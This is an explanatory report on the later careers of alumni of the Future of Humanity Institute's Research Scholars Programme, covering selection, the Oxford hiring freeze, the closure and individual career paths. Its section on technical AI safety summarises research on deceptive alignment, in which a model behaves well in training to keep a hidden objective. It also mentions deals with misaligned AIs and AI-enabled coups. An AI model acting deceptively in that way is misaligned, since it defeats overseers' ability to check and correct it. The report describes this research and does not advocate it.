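# Alumni of the Future of Humanity Institute's Research Scholars Programme and their later careers

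## What the programme was and whom it selected

The Research Scholars Programme gave people early in their research careers two-year salaried posts at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at the University of Oxford. FHI launched the programme in 2018, took on nineteen scholars in the first two rounds and planned to take eight more in a third. FHI closed in April 2024.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, initially for three years. He brought together philosophers, mathematicians, computer scientists and economists to work on big questions about humanity's future, away from the usual academic pressures. According to FHI's memorial website, the ideas it helped to germinate include existential risk (the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of its potential) and AI governance (research and policy work on how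 to steer the development and use of AI).

In its first few years, FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Its funding grew a good deal after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of machines that far outstrip human abilities, and it had around 40 staff just before the pandemic. Sandberg (2024), who was a researcher at FHI, tells this history in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* and warns that his account is neither unbiased nor complete.

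Sandberg recalls that FHI's job advertisements drew many applicants, but staff often found them too narrow and not much interested in connecting their research with other people's. The Research Scholars Programme, led by Owen Cotton-Barratt, was meant to address this. Promising young researchers would spend two years at the Institute learning its broad way of thinking.

Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organisation, provided funding from the start. In July 2018 it recommended up to £13.4 million for FHI over three years, and its grant page, *Future of Humanity Institute*, lists Cotton-Barratt's training programme among the largest parts of the award.

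### How a scholar spent two years

FHI used "macrostrategy" to mean research on which present actions matter most for the long-term future. This work was based on longtermism, the view that improving that future is a key moral priority. Scholars did not have to work full time on macrostrategy, or even on research. According to the early 2021 version of its programme page, *Research Scholars Programme*, FHI wanted them to choose their projects by thinking about long-term consequences first.

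Scholars had most of their time free for projects they chose themselves, with some light structure from FHI. Four times a year, they could opt into a six-week project cycle to work on one discrete research project under a supervisor. The second year included a major project of three to six months, with an emphasis on producing something tangible. Each scholar discussed plans with a personal advisor every fortnight and reviewed their work every quarter with an advisory board they had picked. The programme also provided weekly check-ins, seminars on work in progress, retreats and money for research trips.

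FHI expected more of the value to come from the surroundings than from any of this. Scholars had lunch every day in an office that FHI shared with other research groups and the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. The programme's structure changed over time, so the first scholars may not have had everything described here.

On paper, the job was more conventional. FHI's job description for the second round, *Senior Research Scholar*, offered a full-time, 24-month contract at £32,236 to £36,609 a year, with a possible extension if funding allowed. Like junior academics, scholars were to develop research questions on existential risk and AI strategy, write papers and present them at conferences. The post was in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, an affiliation that mattered a great deal two years later.

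On its programme page, FHI lists fifteen pieces of research that scholars co-authored, from a paper on moral uncertainty to a study in *Science* of measures against COVID-19 in 41 countries. Scholars also ran summer schools, built forecasting software, and advised the Czech and UK governments on the pandemic and the Mexican government on its national AI strategy. FHI chose these highlights itself and noted that they leave out a significant amount of non-public work.

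FHI hoped that many scholars would go on to careers in or close to its own research areas. It called direct research a natural next step, but it also named policy, grantmaking and community-building (recruiting and supporting people who work in those areas). It said that people who already knew they did not want to be researchers could still apply, as long as they were willing to do some research along the way. Going on to work for a foundation or a government was therefore not a failure by FHI's own standard.

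FHI's stated aim was that scholars should leave better able to work out which actions are valuable for the long term. Almost any later job is compatible with that aim, so a list of job titles can't show whether scholars had become better at making those judgements.

### Who got in

FHI recruited on two tracks. Research scholars needed no significant research experience, and typically had or were finishing a degree in a technical subject, which for FHI included economics and analytic philosophy as well as the sciences. Senior research scholars had a doctorate, or a master's degree and some research experience. In practice, both groups did much the same work.

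Applicants wrote a research statement listing questions they were curious about and projects they thought valuable for the world. They described two of the projects in more detail, including their biggest worries about each, but did not have to carry them out afterwards. Those who passed this stage did a trial task (two to four hours of analysis for senior applicants in the second round) and then an interview.

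FHI wanted people who read across fields for fun, habitually thought in quantitative terms and started things without waiting for instructions. It warned that anyone who wanted close management would not thrive, and that anyone with a settled topic would probably do better to start a PhD on it. The intake therefore leaned towards people who had not yet decided what to do, and one would expect such a group to go into a wide range of careers, whatever the programme did for them.

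The admission figures come from *What FHI's Research Scholars Programme is like*, a post the programme's project manager published in August 2020 along with answers to readers' questions.

| Round | Selection | Applications | Scholars |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2018 | about 150 | 9 started |
| Second | early 2019 | about 250 | 10 started |
| Third | autumn 2020 | no figure found | 8 planned |

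The people who started were 6% of applicants in the first round and 4% in the second. A few others turned down offers, so the chance of an offer was a little better. By comparison, FHI's summer fellowship took 27 of about 300 applicants in one year, or 9%. The project manager said some otherwise qualified candidates were rejected because they described the value of their ideas too narrowly, without regard to the long term, or sounded too sure of them.

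Although the programme had few places and the field was small, the available recollections don't suggest that the selectors mainly chose people who already knew them or one another. A member of the selection committee, answering from memory under the same post, wrote that nobody on the committee had known just under half of those admitted. About half of the others had had a single conversation with that member, which leaves roughly a quarter whom a selector knew better. One scholar from the first cohort had spent the previous two years working at an organisation in the effective altruism movement, yet knew none of the other eight even moderately well beforehand and had never heard of four of them. Nobody seems to have checked these recollections.

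FHI opened applications for the third round in the summer of 2020 and planned interviews for 6 to 8 October. It had money available from two Open Philanthropy grants made in May 2020, totalling £1,298,023. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Humanity Institute* entry for that month gives their purpose as hiring future scholars. No public count of the people who actually started has turned up, so eight is only the planned number.

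Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti may have joined in the third round, though the second is also possible. A contributors' profile, CJLPA's *Fin Moorhouse and Luca Righetti*, lists both as research scholars at FHI, and a staff biography, Longview's *Fin Moorhouse*, confirms this for Moorhouse. Neither gives a starting date. The CJLPA profile was published in April 2025, a year after the Institute closed, and still lists both at FHI, so its date doesn't help identify their round.

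At least 19 people went through the programme. The total was 27 if FHI filled all eight places and admitted nobody outside the three rounds.

Nine scholars began in October 2018, but FHI wrote of ten departures in its 2020 notice, *Next steps for departing research scholars*. The project manager counted nineteen scholars that August, which is the total of the two intakes, so an extra entrant cannot explain the difference. The tenth person to leave most likely came from the second intake and left early. FHI told applicants that it would typically be happy for people to leave partway through if another opportunity came up.

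### The freeze and the closure

Starting in 2020, the Faculty of Philosophy froze FHI's hiring and fundraising. Sandberg attributes this to a clash between an institute used to moving fast and a faculty with rigid rules and slow decisions. He says that after the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it still took 308 emails before FHI could spend the money. This is all FHI's account, and the Faculty may well see the causes differently.

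The third round was in progress that autumn, but neither Sandberg nor the memorial site gives the month when the freeze began. There seems to have been no fourth cohort. In early 2021 FHI still expected to open applications that year, but warned that the timeline was more uncertain than usual, partly because of the pandemic. It does not appear to have announced any new scholars after that.

FHI had money for early-career researchers but could not hire freely. In 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $3,121,861 over two years for FHI's programmes for them. According to Sandberg, much of the large 2018 award went unspent because the Faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and then stopped hiring altogether. Scholars held university contracts in that Faculty, so FHI could not simply use its donors' money to employ them. FHI's largest team, which worked on AI governance,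 avoided this restriction by leaving the university in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI.

The timing was bad for scholars who might have liked to stay. The first cohort finished its two years in autumn 2020, and three of the eight members whose plans FHI made public were moving into or continuing in other roles at the Institute. The second cohort, which FHI interviewed in March 2019, would have finished in 2021 at the earliest, and anyone from the third round in late 2022 or after. By then the freeze had been in force for a year or more. It is unclear whether it also ruled out extensions to existing contracts, but most of these later scholars no longer had a realistic prospect of a new post at FHI.

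Sandberg writes that the freeze cost FHI its lead researchers and especially its junior ones, and he describes with some pride the alumni network and the new nonprofits that came out of it. Some of the junior researchers would presumably have left anyway, but others may have gone to an AI company or a funder because the job they wanted in Oxford did not exist. A later job outside FHI is therefore weak evidence that a scholar from the second or third round preferred to work elsewhere.

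In late 2023 the Faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

### Who counts as an alumnus

An alumnus is anyone who was a research scholar or senior research scholar and has since left the programme, including people who left before their two years were up and people who moved to another job at FHI.

FHI ran several schemes that are easy to confuse with the Research Scholars Programme. Its vacancies page, *Open Positions at FHI*, advertised the programme alongside scholarships for students taking a DPhil (Oxford's name for a doctorate), a summer fellowship of six to eight weeks, and visiting fellowships in AI alignment and AI governance. People from the other schemes may accurately describe themselves as former FHI scholars or fellows, but they are alumni of the Research Scholars Programme only if they also held one of its posts.

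Being named on a paper in FHI's list of research by scholars does not establish that someone was in the programme. The list includes a 2020 article on defences against human extinction by Owen Cotton-Barratt, Max Daniel and Anders Sandberg, but only Daniel was a scholar. Cotton-Barratt ran the programme and Sandberg was a senior colleague. Establishing that someone belonged to the programme requires a statement from FHI, a later employer or the person.

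No complete public list of alumni has been found. The memorial site links to archived snapshots of FHI's old website but does not list former scholars. The 2020 notice gives eight names and withholds two at the scholars' request. Those eight are fewer than half of the programme's participants, even if the third round admitted nobody.

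## The first cohort: FHI's published list and what came after

In 2020 FHI announced that ten research scholars would leave that autumn and called them the first to graduate from the programme. It said where eight of them were going. The other two did not want to make their plans public. One of the ten was probably from the second cohort and leaving early.

| Scholar | First destination in 2020 |
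|---|---|
| Ashwin Acharya | Research analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), with a part-time master's in security studies at Georgetown University |
| Ondrej Bajgar | Offer of a DPhil place at Oxford in autonomous intelligent machines and systems |
| Max Daniel | Project manager of the Research Scholars Programme at FHI |
| Ozzie Gooen | $200,000 grant to run the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) |
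| Chris van Merwijk | Researcher in FHI's AI safety team |
| Cassidy Nelson | Acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team, while completing a DPhil |
| Carina Prunkl | Postdoctoral fellow at Oxford's new Institute for Ethics in AI |
| Xavier Tierney | Master's in economics at the London School of Economics |

### Counting the first destinations

Three of the ten (Daniel, van Merwijk and Nelson) took or continued in posts at FHI. Bajgar kept a link with the Institute as a doctoral affiliate, but the British research council EPSRC and the AI company DeepMind were to fund his degree.

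Seven of the eight named scholars stayed in work related to FHI's own, defined broadly to include research and policy work on AI or biotechnology, forecasting, and running the programme itself. The exception is Tierney, who went to study economics. Among all ten scholars, the share is between 70% and 90%, depending on whether the two unnamed scholars stayed in related work.

With only ten people, each judgement about what counts as related moves the result by ten percentage points.

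| What counts | Named scholars who qualify | Share of all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Broad reading | 7 | 70–90% |
| Broad reading without AI ethics (Prunkl) | 6 | 60–80% |
| Broad reading without doctorates (Bajgar) | 6 | 60–80% |
| Broad reading without either | 5 | 50–70% |
| Only related jobs and grants from outside FHI | 3 | 30–50% |

Nelson still counts if doctorates are excluded, because she had a job alongside hers. FHI treated economics as a suitable background for its own applicants, so Tierney's degree may have been preparation for related work. Counting him raises the figure to 80–100%.

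The last row, which covers Acharya, Prunkl and Gooen, is the most useful for judging outside demand. FHI's decision to keep three of its scholars is weak evidence of how other employers rated them, because FHI already knew them and had a programme to staff.

### AI policy and AI ethics

Acharya's new employer, CSET, is a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington. Its staff biography, *Ashwin Acharya*, mentions an earlier summer post there, during which he co-wrote an analysis of the Chinese government's spending on AI research, which was heavy but perhaps less than some people had thought. CSET only opened in 2019, so that summer must have fallen within his two years as a scholar, when he was also working with FHI's AI governance team. He had therefore tried out the job before taking it, which is roughly what FHI hoped scholars would do with their free time.

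As a research analyst, Acharya specialised in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications. He worked on superconducting electronics, the growth of visual surveillance research, and the amount of research in three areas of AI safety. He then moved between policy organisations. The Org's *Ashwin Acharya*, an entry in a commercial staff directory, lists posts at the research group Rethink Priorities, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and the RAND Corporation. The directory is weak evidence by itself, but AI Frontiers' *Ashwin Acharya*, an author's note from August 2025, confirms every post except the one at Rethink Priorities.

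The note accompanies *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025), an article he wrote with Oscar Delaney for AI Frontiers. The article argues that the AI systems companies use internally, months before the public sees anything as capable, are America's greatest technological advantage and also a neglected security risk. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a CSET report on a July 2025 workshop, covers a closely related subject, AI systems that do AI research. Acharya is among its authors, but not one of the six it credits with organising the workshop or leading the drafting. No source names his employer in 2026.

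Prunkl has the most prominent documented role of anyone on the list. The *International AI Safety Report*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reviews the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do and what risks it poses. Prunkl and Stephen Clare were the two lead writers of its November 2025 update (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). By then she was at Inria, France's national institute for computer science. The pair also led the writing of the full report in February 2026 (Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), which drew on an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the update states that the report does not endorse any particular policy. The lead writers therefore had to produce an account of the evidence that governments with very different policies could all use.

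Some of this work goes back to the programme. In 2020 Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone wrote a preprint proposing a new way to classify problems in AI policy, in place of the usual split between near-term and long-term ones. Prunkl also co-wrote a guide for researchers who had to describe the wider impact of their work in submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. A count of related work that excluded AI ethics would have missed Prunkl, who five years later was a lead writer of an international report on AI safety. That seems like a good reason to prefer the broad reading, at least in her case.

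### Technical AI safety

Van Merwijk's best-known work from the programme is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), a preprint he wrote with Evan Hubinger and three others. FHI lists it among the research that scholars did during the programme. It introduced terms that became standard among AI safety researchers.

The paper's argument starts with training, which searches through possible models for one that scores well on an objective the developers have chosen. The model it finds may itself be an optimiser, which searches through possible actions for those that do best by an objective of its own. The paper calls such a model a mesa-optimiser. Training selects for good scores but cannot directly check which objective produced them, so a model could pursue an objective that agrees with the developers' on all the training data and then diverges from it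 in a new situation. The paper calls the problem of making the two objectives match "inner alignment".

The most worrying case in the paper is what it calls deceptive alignment. Suppose a model's objective differs from the developers', and the model understands that it is in training and will be modified if it scores badly. It would then have a reason to score well until training ends, so as to keep its objective, and to stop afterwards. Its good behaviour in training would therefore not be evidence of a good objective. The paper set out conditions under which one might expect deceptive alignment, but did not demonstrate it in a real system.

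Van Merwijk was the second of the paper's five authors, so neither he nor the programme deserves all the credit for its influence. But he went straight from the programme to a research post in FHI's AI safety team, which makes him the clearest case on the list of a scholar whose next job was in the same subject as his most important work on the programme.

Bajgar had also worked on safety as a scholar, in a 2019 working paper called *Shared Safety Module*. His later research is on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone do a task and infers what they are trying to achieve. It can then produce its own policy for the task. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies a version in which the learner chooses which demonstrations to ask for. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct",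 a mathematical guarantee that the learner will, with high probability, end up close to the best possible result. The paper names autonomous driving and robotics as areas where errors would matter.

Bajgar was the paper's first author and presented the work with his colleagues at a conference in Edmonton in August 2025, so he was working in the same field five years after he left the programme. It isn't clear from public sources whether he has finished the doctorate or where he works in 2026.

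### Biosecurity

Nelson was already acting co-lead of FHI's biotechnology team when she left the programme, so the role announced in the notice was a continuation of her existing work. As a scholar she had written about engineered pathogens for the magazine *The Biochemist* and co-written two papers in the journal *Health Security*. One was about the risks of combining AI with biotechnology. The other, written with Anders Sandberg, was about whether biohackers, disgruntled postdocs or bad governments are the greatest danger.

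Her most policy-relevant work from those years is a submission to a UK parliamentary inquiry, Nelson (2019), in *UK Government's approach to emerging infectious diseases and bioweapons*, which she wrote with fourteen others. According to a machine-written abstract, it made four recommendations:

- appoint someone to liaise between bioscientists and the security community;
- make a minister responsible for dual-use research, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends;
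- form a Biosecurity Leadership Council;
- set up a national centre for biosecurity and biosafety.

A later policy paper, the UK Government's *Biological Security Strategy*, committed to creating a UK Biosecurity Leadership Council, a name almost identical to the one in the submission. It also promised a dedicated minister, though for the whole strategy rather than for dual-use research specifically. The shared name suggests some connection to Nelson's work, but other people may have proposed the same body, and no source shows where the government got the idea. COVID-19, which came after Parliament received the submission, also gave ministers reason enough to reorganise biosecurity.

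### Forecasting software

Gooen spent longer on a project from his time as a scholar than anyone else whose career is documented here. He founded QURI in 2019, about a year into the programme, to build software that would help researchers reason about uncertain quantities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund provided the $200,000 mentioned in FHI's notice, which allowed him to continue. In a comment on *QURI is moving into maintenance mode*, he says he joined FHI in 2017, a year before the programme began.

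FHI listed one of his tools, Foretold.io, among the programme's highlights. It was a free forecasting platform where people could enter a full probability distribution instead of one best guess. Someone forecasting the price of a technology in 2030, for example, could draw a curve showing how likely each price was. QURI went on to develop Squiggle, which *Announcing Squiggle Hub* describes as a simple programming language for probabilistic estimation. A user enters each uncertain quantity as a range or a distribution, and Squiggle calculates how uncertain the final answer is. Squiggle Hub is a website for writing and sharing these models.

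QURI, which Gooen started while he was a scholar, was active for about seven years with a very small staff. In June 2026, he announced in *QURI is moving into maintenance mode* (Gooen, 2026) that it would stop developing new software and doing new research. It would formally wind down Foretold.io, which he had built as a scholar and which had not worked for some time. Its successor, Squiggle Hub, and an older estimation tool, Guesstimate, would keep running, and QURI had enough money committed to maintain them for at least four years. Gooen writes that influential researchers still use both tools, but he doesn't give the number of users, so it is hard to say how much difference the tools have made.

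Gooen was about to start work on AI safety at Google DeepMind. He said he had become more worried that advanced AI might arrive soon, that QURI's computing budget was limiting his work, and that he thought the new job had a higher expected value. He also told a reader that most effective altruism funders now concentrate on areas such as technical AI safety and biological risk, and that two larger funders had taken an interest in forecasting but quickly closed those programmes.

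Gooen had already begun to apply his methods to AI safety before he moved into the field. Foresight Institute's 2026 grant entry, *Ozzie Gooen*, lists his main project at QURI as LongtermWiki, a structured collection of information about organisations and debates in AI safety.

### Grantmaking

Daniel stayed at FHI to help run the programme he had just completed. After that he was chief of staff to the philosopher William MacAskill for the book *What We Owe The Future*, a defence of longtermism. He moved into grantmaking in March 2021, when he joined the committee of the EA Infrastructure Fund, according to *EA Funds organisational update*. The fund supports organisations and projects that help the effective altruism movement. He became the fund's chair in mid-2021.

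*EA Infrastructure Fund* (2021) reports that the new committee made 26 grants from 58 applications in its first round, an acceptance rate of 45%, excluding applications the fund rejected immediately. Daniel was one of three permanent members, so these were shared decisions. As chair, he published the fund's reports on its grants for the rest of 2021, and in August 2022 he announced that it would stop funding most university groups.

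In November 2022 he joined Open Philanthropy, the programme's main funder, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy had paid for Wytham Abbey, a historic house near Oxford, as a venue for conferences and workshops. Daniel led the evaluation of whether to continue funding it, and he recommended that Open Philanthropy stop and that the venue's owner, the charity Effective Ventures, sell it. His recommendation drew a good deal of public attention. Effective Ventures made the final decision to sell.

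In a long comment on his forum profile, Max Daniel describes how he reached this view. He first compared the costs of running Wytham with the most that Open Philanthropy would pay for the benefits of its past events, and found the costs clearly too high. The venue would have comfortably met the standard that Open Philanthropy used for grants before raising it in November 2022. He then considered Wytham's future, and expected its costs to fall and its benefits to grow, but not by enough, though he found this a much closer call.

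Last, Daniel considered the money tied up in the building. He compared likely returns on property and shares, and allowed for the rent Effective Ventures was giving up while it held the house. He concluded that keeping it was so expensive that even a new funder for the running costs would probably not make up for it. Bad publicity, which some readers had suspected was the real reason, was among his ten most important considerations but not his top three. He ranked it behind more mundane matters such as the number of bedrooms and bathrooms.

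FHI wanted its scholars to get better at judging which actions are valuable, and this is a rare public example of one of them doing that in his job. It shows careful reasoning and a willingness to recommend closing a project his employer had backed. But Daniel wrote the account himself, after people had criticised the decision, and he gave no figures, so outsiders can't check his calculations.

Max Daniel is Senior Program Officer for Short Timelines Special Projects at Coefficient Giving, according to his current staff page (Coefficient Giving, *Max Daniel*). Older biographies list him as the organisation's chief of staff. His team's director is Claire Zabel, whose staff page says the team looks for and sets up new projects that would be especially helpful if AI transforms society soon (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). Forethought, a research organisation, also lists him as its chair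 (Forethought, *Max Daniel*).

### Who had changed field by 2026

Five of the eight have documented work from 2025 or 2026: Acharya, Bajgar, Daniel, Gooen and Prunkl. Gooen made the clearest change of field, from forecasting software to AI safety. Daniel went from running a research programme to giving out grants, a small move because he had worked for effective altruism organisations before joining FHI. Acharya and Bajgar are still in the fields they entered in 2020. Prunkl moved from an institute for AI ethics to a report on AI safety, and whether that is a change of field depends on how separate one thinks the two are.

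In 2020, three of these five had first destinations that were mainly about AI. By 2025–26, all five were working on AI or on projects to prepare for it. This is a narrower focus than FHI's, which covered many other subjects, but the programme is probably not the main reason for the shift. AI advanced greatly in those years and, as Gooen found, funding shifted towards it.

The comparison leaves out Nelson, van Merwijk and Tierney. Nelson has a background in biosecurity, and including her would make the careers look less alike if she has stayed in that field. The posts she and van Merwijk held in 2020 must have ended by April 2024, when FHI closed.

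## Later scholars: careers traced through public biographies

The Future of Humanity Institute announced the plans of the first scholars to leave in 2020, but no similar notice for later scholars has turned up. Their careers have to be pieced together from biographies that employers, magazines and the scholars themselves put online.

This method favours people whose jobs are publicly listed. Research groups and foundations tend to publish staff pages, and a former scholar who works for one has good reason to mention FHI there. Most civil servants and company employees have no such page, and someone who moved to an unrelated field may have stopped mentioning FHI. A search for former scholars will therefore mostly find people who stayed close to FHI's subjects, even if many others moved on to different work.

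Public sources show that nine more people were in the programme. If FHI filled all eight places in the third round, there were 19 scholars besides the eight FHI named in 2020, so these nine are just under half of them. Some of the other ten probably have public biographies too.

| Scholar | Documented posts after the programme |
|---|---|
| Avital Balwit | Anthropic |
| Damon Binder | Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) |
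| Elise Bohan | None found |
| Carla Zoe Cremer | Doctorate at Oxford (planned) |
| Lukas Finnveden | Open Philanthropy, then Redwood Research |
| Jennifer Lin | Not established |
| Fin Moorhouse | Longview Philanthropy, then Forethought |
| Toby Newberry | Global Priorities Institute |
| Luca Righetti | Open Philanthropy, then the Centre for the Governance of AI |

Six of the nine people in the table, all except Bohan, Cremer and Lin, have a later post in or close to FHI's own fields. So at least 32% (six of 19) stayed in related work, and the true share could be almost anything above that. The range for the first leavers was much narrower, at 70–90%, because FHI had said how many people were leaving and where most of them were going.

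The evidence that Lin and Newberry were scholars is indirect and comes from the Future of Humanity Institute's published list of scholars' research. Lin is the only author of one piece on the list, so she must have been a scholar. Newberry's only co-author was Toby Ord, an established philosopher at FHI, which leaves Newberry as the scholar.

Biographies also go out of date. Moorhouse's profile on the Effective Altruism Forum, where he writes as finm, lists his employer as Longview in the heading and Forethought in the text below it.

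### AI companies and technical safety

Of the nine, only Avital Balwit has a confirmed job at an AI company. She is communications lead at Anthropic and has also worked in grantmaking for AI safety and biosecurity, according to an undated contributor's note in the magazine Asterisk. Her job is not technical, so it is weak evidence of whether the programme prepared people to do safety research at a company. Other former scholars may work at AI companies without having a public biography.

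Lukas Finnveden has stayed closest to the technical side. As a scholar, he wrote forum posts on how well future GPT models might perform and whether prediction is a safe training objective for AI. He then became a research fellow at Open Philanthropy, according to his author page at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He now describes himself as a research analyst at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit.

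The author's page lists *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), which he wrote with Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who had been the programme's project manager, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Rose Hadshar*. *AI-Enabled Coups* examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed many people's cooperation, and soldiers or officials can stop one by refusing to take part. If AI systems could do their work, the people who controlled those systems might no longer need anyone else's consent.

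Finnveden has also looked at whether people should make deals with AI systems whose aims differ from their developers', which is the subject of Forethought's podcast interview *Why make deals with misaligned AIs*. The problem is close to the one in van Merwijk's 2019 paper, where a model has reason to hide its real objective until training ends. To change that incentive, the developers would offer the model something it values if it works honestly or reveals its objective. This would work only if the model expected the developers to keep their side of the deal, which is hard to arrange when they control its training and what it sees.

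FHI's list includes one piece by Jennifer Lin, *Transparency and AGI safety* (2021), a forum post about how understanding the inner workings of AI systems could contribute to the safety of very capable ones. The list dates from early 2021, so it doesn't cover what she did next.

### AI governance

Luca Righetti is the only one of the nine with a confirmed post at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the independent successor to FHI's governance team. Before GovAI, he worked at Open Philanthropy, the programme's main funder. According to his staff biography there (Open Philanthropy's *Luca Righetti*), he joined in December 2021 and had also briefly been a policy adviser to the UK Government's Office for AI. He is now a senior research fellow at GovAI, where he leads a team on the national security risks of advanced AI (current staff page, GovAI's *Luca Righetti*).

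Much of this work consists of threat models, which set out who might want to cause harm, what they would have to do, and which of those steps AI would make easier. A chatbot that solves the step where most plotters fail could add a lot to the danger, while one that repeats what is already in a library may add very little. *AI and Bomb Plots*, one of the publications that GovAI features on his page, is about distinguishing the different effects that language models could have on terrorist bombings. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to describing how they intend their models to behave, and another featured publication is about what those descriptions should have to contain.

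Righetti also advises METR, an organisation that tests AI models, on making such tests and companies' published reports about them more rigorous. He is a mentor at MATS, which pairs people new to AI safety research with experienced mentors. In his MATS profile, *Luca Righetti*, he tells prospective researchers that work on misuse can be sensitive, especially in biosecurity, and that they might write memos and briefings for decision-makers instead of academic papers. His publications are therefore an incomplete guide to his work, and the same must be true of other alumni who work on security.

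Fin Moorhouse, who hosts the podcast *Hear This Idea* with Righetti, came to AI less directly. His earlier work included research on the governance of outer space and policy engagement with the United Nations, according to Longview, which employed him after FHI. He then moved to Forethought, where his first listed article, in March 2025, was *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, written with William MacAskill. An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast progress that could begin once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. They returned to the subject in *Concrete Projects in AGI Preparedness*, dated 26 March 2026 on Forethought's *William MacAskill* page. AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

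Moorhouse has kept up his interest in space. In December 2025 Forethought published his *Space Debris and Launch Denial*, which is partly about whether debris in orbit could stop someone from reaching space. Two obvious ways to get past debris are to launch extra spacecraft and accept some losses, or to shield each one. In reply to readers, Moorhouse explained that launching extras quickly becomes impractical as the loss rate rises. If half of all craft get through, each success takes two launches on average, but if only one in a hundred does, it takes a hundred. He thinks shielding probably helps a lot, which is a big reason he isn't very worried that a reasonably well-resourced country or company would be locked out.

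This is the sort of question one would expect from FHI, and it would be hard to classify by job title. An AI research organisation published the work, but its argument is about orbital engineering and who might control space.

### Biosecurity and grantmaking

Damon Binder is the only one of the nine confirmed to have gone into biosecurity. He came to FHI from theoretical physics, having studied quantum gravity and highly symmetric quantum field theories at Princeton, according to a profile from his time as a senior research scholar (John Monash Foundation's *Dr Damon Binder*). In September 2022 he joined the biosecurity team at Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving (staff page, Coefficient Giving's *Damon Binder*). His is the largest change of field among the nine, and he seems to have made it at FHI, though he might have made it anyway.

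Binder's current research agenda is about the order in which AI will make particular tasks in biological attack and defence trivial. MATS's *Damon Binder (Biosecurity)* describes projects he offers to supervise on designing new pathogens, for attack, and on detecting engineered organisms and developing medical countermeasures, for defence. The projects involve finding the main technical bottleneck for each capability and estimating how fast it is disappearing. The order matters to funders because, if dangerous design becomes easy several years before detection does, they have to fund detection early.

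He applies the same approach well outside biology. In MATS's *Damon Binder (Strategy and Forecasting)*, he asks how fast industrial production would grow after AGI, when advanced nanotechnology would arrive, and whether someone could gain a lead in space before dominating everyone else on Earth. Moorhouse became interested in space by a different route, but he too now asks who could get there and keep others out.

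Binder, Righetti and Finnveden went to work for Open Philanthropy, as Daniel from the first cohort later did. Moorhouse went to Longview, which makes grants and advises donors. So at least four of these nine joined an organisation that gives money away or helps others to do so, though they didn't necessarily make grants themselves. Binder and Finnveden were hired to do research, Moorhouse also worked on research projects, and Righetti's biography doesn't give his role at Open Philanthropy. Of the nine biographies, only Balwit's explicitly mentions grantmaking.

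Open Philanthropy hired three of the nine people traced here, a large share. It had funded the programme from the start, so it would have known about the scholars, and FHI's hiring freeze left many of them with little prospect of staying in Oxford. Three in nine may well overstate its share of the whole programme, though, because Open Philanthropy publishes staff biographies, which make the people it hired easier to trace than most.

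### Academia and writing

None of the nine has a confirmed permanent academic post. By June 2022 Toby Newberry was a Parfit Scholar at the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research group that had shared FHI's office. The institute called him and four others "research scholars" too, so a search for alumni by that title alone will include people who were not in FHI's programme.

Newberry's paper with Ord, *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021), is about what to do if you aren't sure which moral theory is right. In the parliamentary approach, you imagine delegates for each theory, in proportion to your confidence in it, who bargain and vote over your decisions. If you give one theory a 60% chance of being true and another 40%, the second theory's delegates can get their way on the matters they care about most by giving way on others. If you just followed the likelier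 theory, the less likely one would never affect what you did, however high the stakes were under it.

Elise Bohan wrote for a wider public. Booktopia's *Read a Q&A with Elise Bohan, author of Future Superhuman* (2022) introduces her as a senior research scholar with a doctorate in Big History who had written the first book-length history of transhumanism, the view that exploring ways of living beyond the limits of present human biology would be valuable. Her book *Future Superhuman* asks what such a future might be like, and she discussed it in a radio interview, RNZ's *Elise Bohan* (2022). In *The transhuman era*, an essay for *Griffith Review*, she recalls that she had long expected a world full of AI but had felt protected because it seemed a couple of decades away. She was still at FHI in June 2022, and no later post has turned up.

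### Cremer and Kemp's case against the field's founding ideas

Carla Zoe Cremer is the clearest evidence that not all scholars adopted FHI's outlook. While on the programme, she co-wrote a prize-winning paper on early warning signs for the democratic governance of AI. CERN's biographical page, *Cremer, Carla Zoe*, confirms that she was a research scholar and says she would begin a doctorate in computational neuroscience at Oxford in autumn 2021 on an FHI scholarship. In December 2021, probably after leaving the programme, she and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published a long criticism of the field.

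Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates research on existential risk. They trace it largely to Bostrom, FHI's founder, and say it combines transhumanism, total utilitarianism and strong longtermism. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximise total wellbeing, whoever has it and whenever they live. Strong longtermism holds that in at least some situations we ought to do whatever we expect to have the best effect on the far future. Cremer and Kemp do not say that everyone in the field accepts all three beliefs.

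Their main objection is that these values are part of the definition of existential risk itself. Bostrom counts a failure to reach technological maturity as a permanent loss of humanity's potential. By technological maturity he means something close to the greatest physically possible productivity and control over nature. If people lived sustainably and fairly for another billion years but made no major technological progress, that would be an existential catastrophe under this definition, in the same category as a nuclear war that killed everyone next year. A researcher who uses the definition to decide which risks matter therefore accepts a contested view of what the future is for, perhaps without noticing.

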